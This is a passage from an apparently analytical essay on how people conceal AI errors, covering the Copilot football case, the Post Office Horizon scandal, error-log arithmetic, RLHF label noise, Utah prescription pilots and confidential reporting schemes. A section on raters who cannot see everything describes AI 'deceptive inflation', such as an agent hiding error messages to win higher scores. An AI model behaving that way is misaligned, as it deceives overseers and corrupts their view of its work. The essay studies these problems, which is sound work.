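The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (22 February 2026) found that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January, and so concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that neither he nor O'Hara initially knew about it. However, the committee understood that someone had disclosed it within the force by 6 January. MPs had asked Guildford about AI five weeks earlier, and they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out more before he returned.

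On that finding, Guildford did not conceal the error in the sense used here, because he did not know where it came from and believed the false account he passed on. It is harder to tell whether anybody else concealed it. The match itself was no longer a secret after 1 December, so only its source could still be hidden, as with the consultant who blames a typing error. The intelligence manager presumably remembered using Copilot, but no official document has established who asked the manager about it, when, or what the manager answered.

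The Google story could have arisen without anybody lying. Guildford wrote in his letter of 15 January that the Copilot search was "in addition to" a Google search by the force's dedicated football officer. If whoever prepared Guildford's note asked only that officer, he could have truthfully answered that he had googled it, and the chief constable would have received a false explanation. Someone may also have known about Copilot and let the Google story stand. The chief constable would have given Parliament the same evidence in either case.

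If someone did keep quiet deliberately, they may have had reasons other than embarrassment about trusting a false answer. An employee who used a tool without permission has reason to say nothing to avoid being disciplined, whether or not the output was right. A junior employee might also hesitate to contradict a chief constable who has just spoken on national television.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, examined the case next. On 26 August 2026, it announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It says that Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny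 of the report to the Safety Advisory Group. The IOPC listed no allegation about the evidence to MPs, and none that anyone hid an error. So far, no official body has established that anyone in the force concealed the use of AI to protect a reputation.

#### A small error in a larger account

Guildford told MPs in December that the invented match had made no material difference to the report. He had a point, because the advisory group had already decided to exclude the fans a week before the police wrote the report, and the police had told it about other risks, including large protests and concern in local communities. Lord Mann observed that nobody rang the London police about the match, which also suggests that nobody relied on it much.

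Besides the match, Cooke listed seven other false statements in the same report. West Midlands Police wrote, for example, that Maccabi fans in Amsterdam had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter. The force also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. The Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200, and the force's own records gave about 2,000. Guildford called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption" about the whole operation, which lasted several days, but the report gave it as a fact.

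Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police, who expected Maccabi's fans to cause trouble and exaggerated the evidence that they had done so. He connected only the West Ham match with AI. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot, but it did not say which. Guildford's letters in January had traced only the match to Copilot. There is no sign that he knew Copilot was the source of any other claims, but his correction, like the earlier explanations, covered only the error that someone had asked him about.

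The surviving records affected what investigators could find out. The Copilot search left a dated email, from which Guildford's staff could trace the match into the silver plan, the gold meeting and the report. There was much less evidence of what was said at the meeting where Dutch police described the disorder in Amsterdam. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

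### Post Office Horizon

West Midlands Police corrected its account of the match about six weeks after Lord Mann exposed it. The Post Office, which is owned by the British government, defended its accounting software, Horizon, for about twenty years. Horizon was supplied by the technology company Fujitsu and contained no AI. But subpostmasters, who ran Post Office branches, had to answer for computer-generated figures that they often could not check.

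The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference. Many paid out of their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Subpostmasters who rang its helpline have described being told that nobody else was having problems.

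In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug in Horizon that had affected about 60 branches. The meeting notes recorded a risk that publicity could make branches lose confidence in Horizon, and a possible effect on court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its data. That autumn the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey who blamed Horizon for her losses. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

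Being honest about Horizon became harder with each conviction. In 2000 it would have meant telling branches that the new software, like most software, had faults, but by 2013 it meant telling hundreds of people that the evidence against them might be unreliable. In July of that year Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, put this in writing, but only to his client. He concluded that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions had known about bugs and had not told the courts. A few weeks later he wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of a regular call about Horizon problems. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not see his first advice until November 2020.

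Shortly before she gave evidence to MPs in 2015, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could alter branch accounts remotely. She asked for "the true answer", but added, "I need to say no it is not possible." Fujitsu could do it. Vennells told the later public inquiry that she had been too trusting and that colleagues had not given her important information. Whatever she believed, a subordinate reading that email would have known which answer was welcome. Guildford's colleagues may have sensed the same after he publicly denied an AI search, although there is no evidence that anybody did.

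Subpostmasters took a decade to expose the concealment. In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and Alan Bates founded a campaign group. In 2019, after 555 claimants sued, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. He described the Post Office's denials as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament quashed most of the others in 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

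In July 2025, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, which covers the harm to victims and compensation. He reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The phrase "should have known" includes people who never asked, and they did not conceal anything in the sense used here. Williams left who was responsible to later volumes.

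The legal setting made Horizon unusually easy to defend. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The best evidence was in error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled, and subpostmasters who did not know the logs existed could not ask for them. Few AI users can prosecute the people who complain about their tools, as the Post Office could. But a bank that rejects a loan on an AI system's advice, or a council that uses one to look for benefit fraud, also holds most of the records that a complainant would need.

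### Who knew, who spoke and what broke the silence

| | Who knew early on | Who gave the false account | What broke the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Schwartz, who knew that the cases came from ChatGPT | LoDuca and Schwartz | Opposing lawyers looked for the cases, and the judge ordered the two lawyers to explain |
| West Midlands Police | The intelligence manager, who had used Copilot | Guildford and O'Hara, who according to MPs had not initially been told | Lord Mann knew there had been no such match, and an interviewee told inspectors about Copilot |
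| Post Office Horizon | Fujitsu and Post Office staff who dealt with the bugs | Prosecutors, witnesses and executives, some of whom may have believed it | Subpostmasters sued and obtained internal documents |

In all three cases, someone else knew more about the error than the person who spoke for the organisation. LoDuca signed a brief that Schwartz had researched. Guildford answered for a search he had not made, and Vennells for software that engineers at another company maintained. Most organisations work this way, usually without harm. Problems arise when the person at the top treats a briefing as first-hand knowledge. Guildford said "I am told" in both hearings, which was accurate, but "We do not use AI" went well beyond what anybody could have told him about one search.

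Outsiders could show that the output was wrong but not how the error had happened. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases and found nothing, and Lord Mann spotted the error from his knowledge of football. The explanation came out when someone with authority questioned the people who had done the work or demanded their documents. The MPs asked the chief constable about AI and twice got a second-hand answer, while the inspectors learned about Copilot by interviewing more junior staff. An investigator who wants to know whether an organisation used AI should therefore start with the person who typed the question.

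Ease of checking probably explains much of the difference in how long the silence lasted. Anyone can find out within minutes whether a court case or a football match exists, but a £2,000 shortfall in a branch account could be a bug, a mistake or a theft. AI tools produce both kinds of output. A false risk score or an unfair ranking of job applicants is much more like the Horizon shortfall than the West Ham match. Some AI tools are also harder to investigate than Horizon was, because the same question can get a different answer the next day. Without a saved copy of the original output, even an honest overseer might be unable to show what she had relied on.

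Like the court records of lawyers' AI errors, these cases leave out concealed errors that never came to light. If Copilot had named a real match but given the wrong score, Lord Mann might not have noticed, and the intelligence manager would probably never have had to explain where the information came from.

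## What unreported errors do to oversight and to training

Organisations often decide how far to trust an AI system by counting the errors that people report. If people leave errors out, the count is too low and the system looks better than it is. Missing reports can also affect the system itself, because some developers train models on people's judgements of the outputs.

### How a bad record comes to look good

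Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them are wrong. Overseers detect 30 of these errors and report 12. The system's true error rate is 5 percent, but the error log shows 12 errors in 1,000 outputs, an apparent error rate of 1.2 percent. In general:

apparent error rate = true error rate × share detected × reporting rate

In this example, the product is 5% × 60% × 40% = 1.2%. A reporting rate of 40 percent is plausible, since hospital staff also leave many of the errors they notice out of incident reports.

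A manager who sees only the log cannot tell which of the three factors has changed. If the log shows six errors next month instead of 12, the drop could have any of the three causes in the table.

| | Wrong outputs | Detected | Reported | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 30 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Overseers report half as often | 50 | 30 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Overseers detect half as many errors | 50 | 15 | 6 | 0.6% |
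| The AI makes half as many errors | 25 | 15 | 6 | 0.6% |

The AI has improved only in the last row, but the log is the same in all three rows. The log can also make an improved AI look worse. If the developer cuts wrong outputs to 30 in the same month that the hospital persuades staff to report 80 percent of the errors they detect, the log will show about 14 errors.

A false record does the most damage when an organisation uses it to decide how much checking to do. In the first month, overseers may have corrected all 30 of the errors they detected, including the 18 they kept quiet about, so that only 20 got through. If the manager now ends checking because the recorded error rate is 1.2 percent, she will expect about 12 errors per 1,000 outputs to get through, but about 50 will. The log understated both the AI's errors and the overseers' work in correcting them.

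A good record can also make people check less carefully. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a guide based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "calibration debt" to mean a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. They argue that the gap grows through repeated satisfactory use, and that serious failures may be too rare to close it. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how common this is. If they are right, the third row of the table will often follow the second, because fewer reports make the system look safer, so overseers check less closely and find even fewer errors to report.

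### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Some regulators plan from the start to relax supervision as a system's record grows. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a year-long pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. To keep the risks low, the state lets the system prescribe only approved topical treatments and requires it to turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

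The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of supervision for such pilots. At first, two independent physicians licensed in Utah must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The company can apply for lighter supervision once physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has missed no "hard stops", the rules that make it block or refer a patient. In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. In the last stage, they audit at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a reported harm or clinical disagreement. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), from the medical news site ASCO AI in Oncology, gives slightly different details, such as a single physician approving each prescription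 for the first 100 patients.

Doctors, not the patients who use the app, do the checking in this pilot. At least one member of the physician team, Zaid Fadul, is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. Each prescription goes out under the licence of an overseeing physician, and the office's agreement with the company (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring the system. Outside auditing firms and academic health organisations also review decision logs after the company removes patients' identities. There is no sign that anyone involved has hidden an error.

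Physicians can easily be honest about errors in the first stage, because a physician who rejects a prescription before it goes out has not yet relied on it. When she reviews prescriptions after they go out, the patient may already be using the wrong cream, and the prescription may carry her own name. The company therefore earns lighter supervision with evidence from the first stage, when its reviewers have the least to be embarrassed about. That is a strength of the design, but the reporting rate from that stage may not hold in later ones.

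Small gaps in the record matter more when thresholds are strict. For another pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. If physicians in a similar pilot disagreed with the AI on 15 of 1,000 requests, agreement would be 98.5 percent and the company should not advance. But if they failed to record six of those disagreements, for whatever reason, agreement would appear to be 99.1 percent and the company would advance.

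A record of no failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that misses a hard stop in 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. If people report only half of the misses, a system that misses 2 percent has the same chance of a clean record.

A physician and the AI can make the same mistake, so even a complete record of agreement does not show that the AI was right. The American College of Physicians argued in a joint letter that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. The letter was about an earlier Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews that produced the pilot's first five months of results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The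 state has since begun an independent review.

Utah also asks for a figure that could reveal a false record. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* says the office expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. When two doctors give different answers, the AI must disagree with at least one of them. So if doctors disagree with each other in 6 percent of a set of cases, even a perfect AI should disagree with the average doctor in at least 3 percent of that set, provided the doctors answered without seeing the AI's recommendation. A reported rate of 1 percent would suggest that reviewers were deferring to the AI or that some disagreements were missing. To find out which, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the cases.

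### What the training process receives

In training on human feedback, people score a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training is based only on these scores, so if nobody flags a wrong output, it is treated as a good one.

Suppose that an output scores −1 if someone flags it as wrong and +1 otherwise, and that nobody flags a correct output. Correct outputs then always score +1. If people flag a share *f* of the wrong outputs, those score 1 − 2*f* on average:

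gap between right and wrong outputs = 1 − (1 − 2*f*) = 2*f*

| What overseers do | Share of wrong outputs flagged | Average score of a wrong output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and report every error | 100% | −1 | 2 |
| Detect 60% and report all of those | 60% | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Detect 60% and report 40% of those | 24% | +0.52 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the average wrong output gets a positive score. Correct outputs score higher, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but the gap is only about a quarter of what it would be with perfect flagging.

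Machine-learning researchers call wrong scores of this kind label noise. Their recent work mostly concerns automatic checkers, such as software that runs a program to see whether it works, but the arithmetic is the same for people. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls it a false positive when a checker rewards a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. If the checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, the strength of the training signal is proportional to:

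*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Concealment produces only false positives, so the noise is one-sided. In the last row of the table, 76 percent of wrong outputs pass and no correct ones fail, so *J* is 0.24. The gap is 0.48, twice *J*, because the scores run from −1 to +1.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that learning reverses when *J* falls below zero. Concealment alone cannot cause this, because *J* only falls to zero even if nobody reports any errors. The paper also analyses a common training method that compares several answers to one question and divides the differences in score by how much the scores vary. When people flag very few errors, the scores hardly vary, and dividing by a small number makes the remaining differences larger. If 5 percent of the answers are wrong, the paper's formula gives a gap in the last row of 48 percent of full strength instead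 of 24 percent.

Experiments also suggest that training can tolerate many scoring errors in one direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the scores used to train a model to write code. When the scoring failed 5 percent of correct programs and passed 5 percent of faulty ones, the model's best average test score was 0.892. When the scoring passed half of the faulty programs, the best average was 0.878, and when it was no better than chance, 0.781. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the researchers did not test scoring that passed as many as 76 percent of wrong answers. Even so, a developer whose users underreport errors of every kind may lose less than the table suggests.

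### When people hide the worst errors

People are unlikely to hide every kind of error equally often. A doctor can report a misspelt drug name without much embarrassment, but a report that she signed a note with ten times the right dose may damage her reputation. Suppose that overseers detect every error but report 80 percent of the minor ones and 20 percent of the grave ones. The average scores are:

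minor error: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6

grave error: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = +0.6

Correct outputs still score +1, so a model that can easily get the answer right will still learn to do so. But when reducing one kind of error means making more of the other, training favours grave errors. A minor error scores 1.6 points less than a correct output and a grave error only 0.4 less, so one minor error lowers the total score as much as four grave ones.

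For example, a developer might compare two versions of a note-drafting program. One makes 10 minor errors in every 100 notes, and the other makes 20 grave ones. With perfect flagging, the first version would average 0.8 and the second 0.6. With embarrassed overseers, the averages are:

10 minor errors: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × (−0.6) = 0.84

20 grave errors: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.92

The version with twice as many errors, all of them serious, now gets the higher score. Training moves the model toward whatever scores best, so nobody has to choose this version deliberately.

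The usual formula for *J* doesn't capture this problem, since it assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studied training with software tests that wrongly passed some faulty programs, offers some evidence that averages can mislead. As the theory predicted, training did not amplify the errors on average. But in one run, nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs clustered in particular tasks. Because the study used software tests rather than human overseers with reputations to protect, it supports the point about averages but not the assumption that people hide grave errors more often.

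To correct for unreported errors, a developer needs a separate reporting rate for each kind of error, not just the overall rate. Suppose that a system makes 40 minor errors and 10 grave ones, and overseers report 32 of the minor errors and two of the grave ones, or 68 percent overall. The developer can divide the 34 reports by 0.68 and correctly estimate that there were 50 errors. But if she does the same for the grave errors alone, she will estimate that there were about three when there were 10. Utah has made a similar change to its Doctronic pilot. The company could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250, so a good record with one group no longer counts toward lighter supervision of the others.

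#### When other people find the grave errors

Other people are more likely to discover grave errors, because harm gives them a reason to look, and this might correct the scores. If others discover and flag a share *c* of the grave errors that overseers keep quiet about, the average score of a grave error becomes:

0.6 − 1.6*c*

The average score for a grave error falls to −0.6, the score of a minor error, when *c* is 75 percent. When *c* is higher, training discourages grave errors more strongly than minor ones, as it should. When *c* is below about 38 percent, a grave error still earns a positive score on average.

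These shares count only discoveries that reach the training data. For that to happen, the person who finds the error has to learn that an AI produced it, and someone has to tell the developer which output was wrong before the developer trains on it. If only half of the discoveries get that far, a grave error's average score would still be −0.2 even if outsiders found every hidden one, which is better than the score for a minor error. If a consultant gives her client the right figure but blames a typing mistake for the wrong one, the AI's output keeps its score of +1.

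Outside discovery therefore works best when the harm appears quickly and people can trace it to a particular output. A crash caused by faulty code may meet both conditions, particularly if the AI tool's developer also runs the software, but a wrong risk score that delays a cancer diagnosis by two years meets neither. The assumption about embarrassment may also not hold for very serious errors. If overseers disclose disasters but hide moderately serious errors, as Schantl and Wagenhofer's model would suggest, training will discourage disasters and favour moderately serious errors over trivial ones.

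### Raters who cannot see everything

Researchers have also studied people who give wrong scores in good faith. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did and score what they believe happened. It proves that if training on their scores leads away from the best possible behaviour, the resulting system must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the system gets better scores while raters overestimate it by more, as an agent might by hiding error messages. In "overjustification", it does worse work to make its good behaviour easier to see, as an agent might by spending time on needless progress reports.

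An overseer who conceals an error leaves the developer in much the same position as those raters, because the developer sees the score but not what the overseer knows. Showing a rater with a partial view more of the AI's work will improve her scores, but it won't help with an overseer who has already seen the error and is hiding it. Better tools for detecting errors might even lower the reporting rate, if the extra errors she finds are ones she would rather not admit.

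None of these papers measured how often people knowingly leave an AI's errors unflagged. They treat wrong scores as honest mistakes, software faults or noise that the researchers added, so they show what concealment could do to training but not how much it does. Its effect also depends on who gives the feedback. Many developers pay people to compare outputs, and these raters have little reason to hide an error because they have not relied on the outputs. The risk is greater when a developer trains on feedback from people who use the tool at work. Even then, a doctor may be willing to click an anonymous thumbs-down button on a note that she would never mention in a signed incident report.

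## Protecting people who report their own mistakes

A doctor who would click an anonymous button but not sign an incident report is reacting to the consequences she could face for each. Employers and lawmakers can change those consequences by protecting people who report their own errors or by punishing people who don't. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and airlines, which have tried both.

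### What hospitals leave out of their records

Measuring how much harm goes unreported requires looking for it without relying on the reports. The inspector general of the US health department did this by reviewing the records of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2018. The reviewers found 299 events that had harmed patients, and the inspector general later asked the hospitals about 266 of them. The hospitals' incident reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49 percent of these 266 events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). It was unclear whether the systems had captured another 16 percent.

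Most of this was probably not concealment. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often did not consider the event harm, or said they did not normally record events of that kind. Many of the events also involved no mistake. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that 43 percent of such harm was preventable.

An earlier investigation distinguishes more clearly between the reasons that staff don't report harm. In 2012, HHS OIG estimated that incident reporting systems captured 14 percent of harm events. Hospital administrators said that staff had not seen another 61 percent as reportable. The remaining 25 percent were events that staff commonly reported but had not this time. Staff therefore reported a little over a third of the events they would normally have reported (14 of every 39). Any events they kept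 quiet about to protect their reputation are probably in the 25 percent, along with events they forgot or were too busy to report.

Hospitals may have improved since then, but the two figures are hard to compare because the later investigation also counted events that hospitals found through other surveillance.

Promising not to punish people would do little about the 61 percent, because those staff did not think they had anything to report. A hospital that wants staff to report AI errors first has to define what counts as one. A tired doctor can follow the rule "Report any wrong dose in a signed note, even if the patient never took it." If the rule is only "Report AI safety concerns," she has to decide whether a mistake she has already corrected is a concern, and she has a personal interest in deciding that it isn't.

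### Why a better team can have a worse record

In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units and found that detected medication error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. She had expected units with good leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. Her explanation was that the rates depended on how willing staff were to report errors as well as on how many they made, and that willingness might matter more when errors have serious consequences.

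Interviews supported her. In one of the more punitive units, a nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers in the more open units talked about their own mistakes with staff. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that detected error rates rose almost linearly with a unit's openness.

Eight units is a very small sample, and the study could not rule out that the open units also made more errors. Researchers who later studied a larger group of nursing units found fewer reported medication errors where nurses paid close attention to safety and trusted their manager. A good team may report a larger share of its errors and also make fewer, so its count of reported errors can be higher or lower than a worse team's.

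A manager comparing two teams that use the same note-drafting program needs to check a sample of their notes as well as the error log. Suppose one team logs 20 errors per 1,000 notes and the other logs five. She has someone reread 500 notes from each team and finds 15 errors in each sample, which suggests that both teams have about 30 errors per 1,000 notes. The first team has therefore logged about two thirds of its errors and the second about a sixth. If she had praised the second team for logging fewer errors, the first would have learned to report less.

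### Confidential reports in aviation

Pilots who make a mistake in American airspace can report it to an agency that has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so in 1975 it asked NASA to collect the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time and sends it back as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. Its analysts then remove anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for those identities and says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

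The FAA may still learn about the mistake in some other way, such as from a controller. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
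- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days.

A pilot has 10 days to file a report, counted from the violation or from when she knew or should have known about it. AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report* explains that under an older version of the rule, the 10 days always ran from the flight, so a pilot who discovered her mistake two weeks later had already lost the protection. Overseers of AI would need the newer rule, since they may find an error months after relying on it. The words "should have known" stop people from extending the deadline by refusing to look.

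A deadline also discourages delays that make honesty harder, because an overseer whose protection ends after 10 days has a reason to report her mistake before then.

In the worked example from the section on reputation, an overseer who reports an error in confidence keeps a reputation of 0.53, the same as someone who successfully hides one, unless somebody else finds the error. If that happens, she can show the receipt for her report, and her reputation falls to 0.25, as if she had admitted the error openly. If she had been caught hiding it, her reputation would have fallen to 0.05. Apart from the effort of filling in the form, reporting is better for her than silence, however small the chance of discovery.

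However, a radiologist who reports a missed bleed only to a confidential system is still concealing the error from the patient it harmed, even though her report helps the people who maintain the scanning tool. ASRS was designed to find hazards, and the FAA's rules leave every other reporting duty in place.

#### Copying the system for AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance that similarly encourages hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and without identifying details, for example through patient safety organisations. Federal law has protected the confidentiality of reports to these organisations since 2005.

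Removing identities from these reports may be harder than in aviation. To find out why a tool failed, a developer needs the input and output, which the tool's logs usually link to a user's account. The employer may also be able to read those logs. A hospital could have an outside body retrieve the record and pass on only the technical details, but this won't protect the only radiologist in a small town if the case is unusual.

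ASRS's exclusion of accidents would also work badly in medicine. NASA passes accident reports to the FAA and to crash investigators with the names attached. Aviation loses little by this, because investigators examine a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. When a patient dies after an AI tool misses a bleed, the death may look like the normal course of an illness. If protection ended whenever a patient was harmed, the hospital would lose the reports it most needed.

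Pilots and others have sent ASRS more than two million reports. That is good evidence that people will use a confidential system, but nobody knows how many mistakes they kept to themselves, so the reporting rate is unknown.

### When the hospital tells the patient

Some American hospitals have tried to make it safer for staff to be honest with patients by handling the consequences themselves. The University of Michigan's health system began its programme in 2001. When care goes wrong, the hospital investigates, tells the patient what it found, and apologises and offers compensation if the care was unreasonable. If the care was reasonable, the hospital explains why and defends its staff in court if necessary.

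In a 2010 study, Kachalia and colleagues used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the programme was fully in place. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took 0.95 years to resolve, down from 1.36, and the hospital's average monthly liability costs fell by more than half. However, the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the programme. The university also insured itself and employed its doctors, which made it easier to promise them support.

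Mello and colleagues followed a similar programme at four Massachusetts hospitals from 2013 to 2015 and published the results in 2017. Of 989 events, 91 percent did not qualify for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000, and only 5 percent of the 989 events led to a claim or lawsuit. A 2018 follow-up compared these hospitals with similar ones. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the programme hospitals, and liability did not get worse at any of them.

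Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested these laws with eight years of claims data from a national insurer that covered 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly operate, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

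This is probably because a patient can first learn of an error from the apology. The law keeps the doctor's words out of the trial, but the patient can still hire a lawyer and find other evidence. Many of the laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, so they cover "I'm sorry this happened" but not "I misread the scan." In Michigan, the patient also learned about the error, but from a hospital that had already investigated and was prepared to pay.

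All of these studies measured claims and costs, which hospitals worry about, but none measured whether doctors reported more of their mistakes. They show that an employer can tell patients the truth without a large increase in lawsuits, which removes one common reason for telling staff to say nothing.

#### If the mistake began with an AI tool

Recent rules and guidance on medical AI deal mainly with telling patients that a doctor used it, and much less with telling them that it was wrong. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to tell patients when AI directly affects their care. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's condition, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A patient who receives a reviewed message may not know that AI wrote it, and so may have no reason to ask about the AI if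 the advice turns out to be wrong.

Ordinary duties to disclose medical errors apply whatever caused the error, so the radiologist must tell her patient that the first reading was wrong. It is less clear whether she must also mention the scanning tool's low score, though doing so may help both her and the patient. The studies of mock jurors suggest that people do not generally think worse of a doctor for following a hospital's AI system. A hospital could settle the question by adding a line about AI to its existing disclosure form, so that no doctor has to decide alone whether mentioning the tool will sound like an excuse.

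### Judging overseers on how they checked

Employers can also use process accountability, which means judging employees on how carefully they made a decision rather than on how it turned out. Simonson and Staw tested this in 1992 with a version of Staw's investment experiment. Participants who expected the researchers to judge their reasoning put less money into a failing choice than those who expected to be judged on results. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did setting a minimum result in advance and agreeing to change course if the investment missed it. The escalation effect itself often fails to appear, so a remedy from the same kind of experiment deserves some caution.

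In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. Making people answer for results can therefore improve their checking, even if it later gives them a reason to hide what they missed.

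Chang and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over a longer period. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Those who answered for results made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for process shared knowledge more effectively. People who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the results group.

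For an overseer, process means the checks she could have done with what she knew at the time. A law firm might require her to open every cited case, and a hospital might require her to read a scan before seeing the AI's score. If an error is found, reviewers should see the case mixed in with others that turned out well, without knowing which is which. Otherwise they will probably judge the checking by the result, since hindsight makes almost any check look inadequate.

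Records of these checks would alter the reputation example. Of the 100 overseers who admitted an error there, 25 were skilled. Suppose that 80 percent of the skilled ones and 40 percent of the others had done the required checks. That makes 20 skilled and 30 less skilled people with good records:

belief after admission, with a good record = 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.40

belief after admission, with a poor record = 5 / (5 + 45) = 0.10

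If nothing else changes, an overseer with a good record does better by reporting an error when outsiders find at least 27 percent of hidden errors, down from 58 percent before. An overseer with a poor record does better by staying silent unless outsiders find at least 90 percent. Judging people on process makes honesty easier for those who checked but harder for those who didn't, who probably make more errors. An employer could offset this by treating prompt reporting as part of the process, so that someone who skipped a check can still get credit for reporting the error.

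Overseers can also satisfy a process standard without really checking. If the software records how long each note stays open, some doctors will leave notes open without reading them. Managers can reduce this by recording a judgement instead of an action, such as the radiologist's own reading before she sees the score. They can also use Simonson and Staw's minimum result by agreeing, before they buy a tool, on the error rate at which they will stop using it. If the manager who chose the tool then cancelled the contract, she would be following the plan instead of announcing that she was wrong.

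### Does protection excuse carelessness?

The main objection to these protections is that people who expect no punishment will take less care. A patient harmed by a doctor who approved an AI note without reading it may also reasonably feel that someone should be held responsible. Pilots once had broader immunity under ASRS. Langhorne Bond, the FAA's administrator in the late 1970s, disliked what he called "blanket immunity", and the agency limited it to the conditions that apply today.

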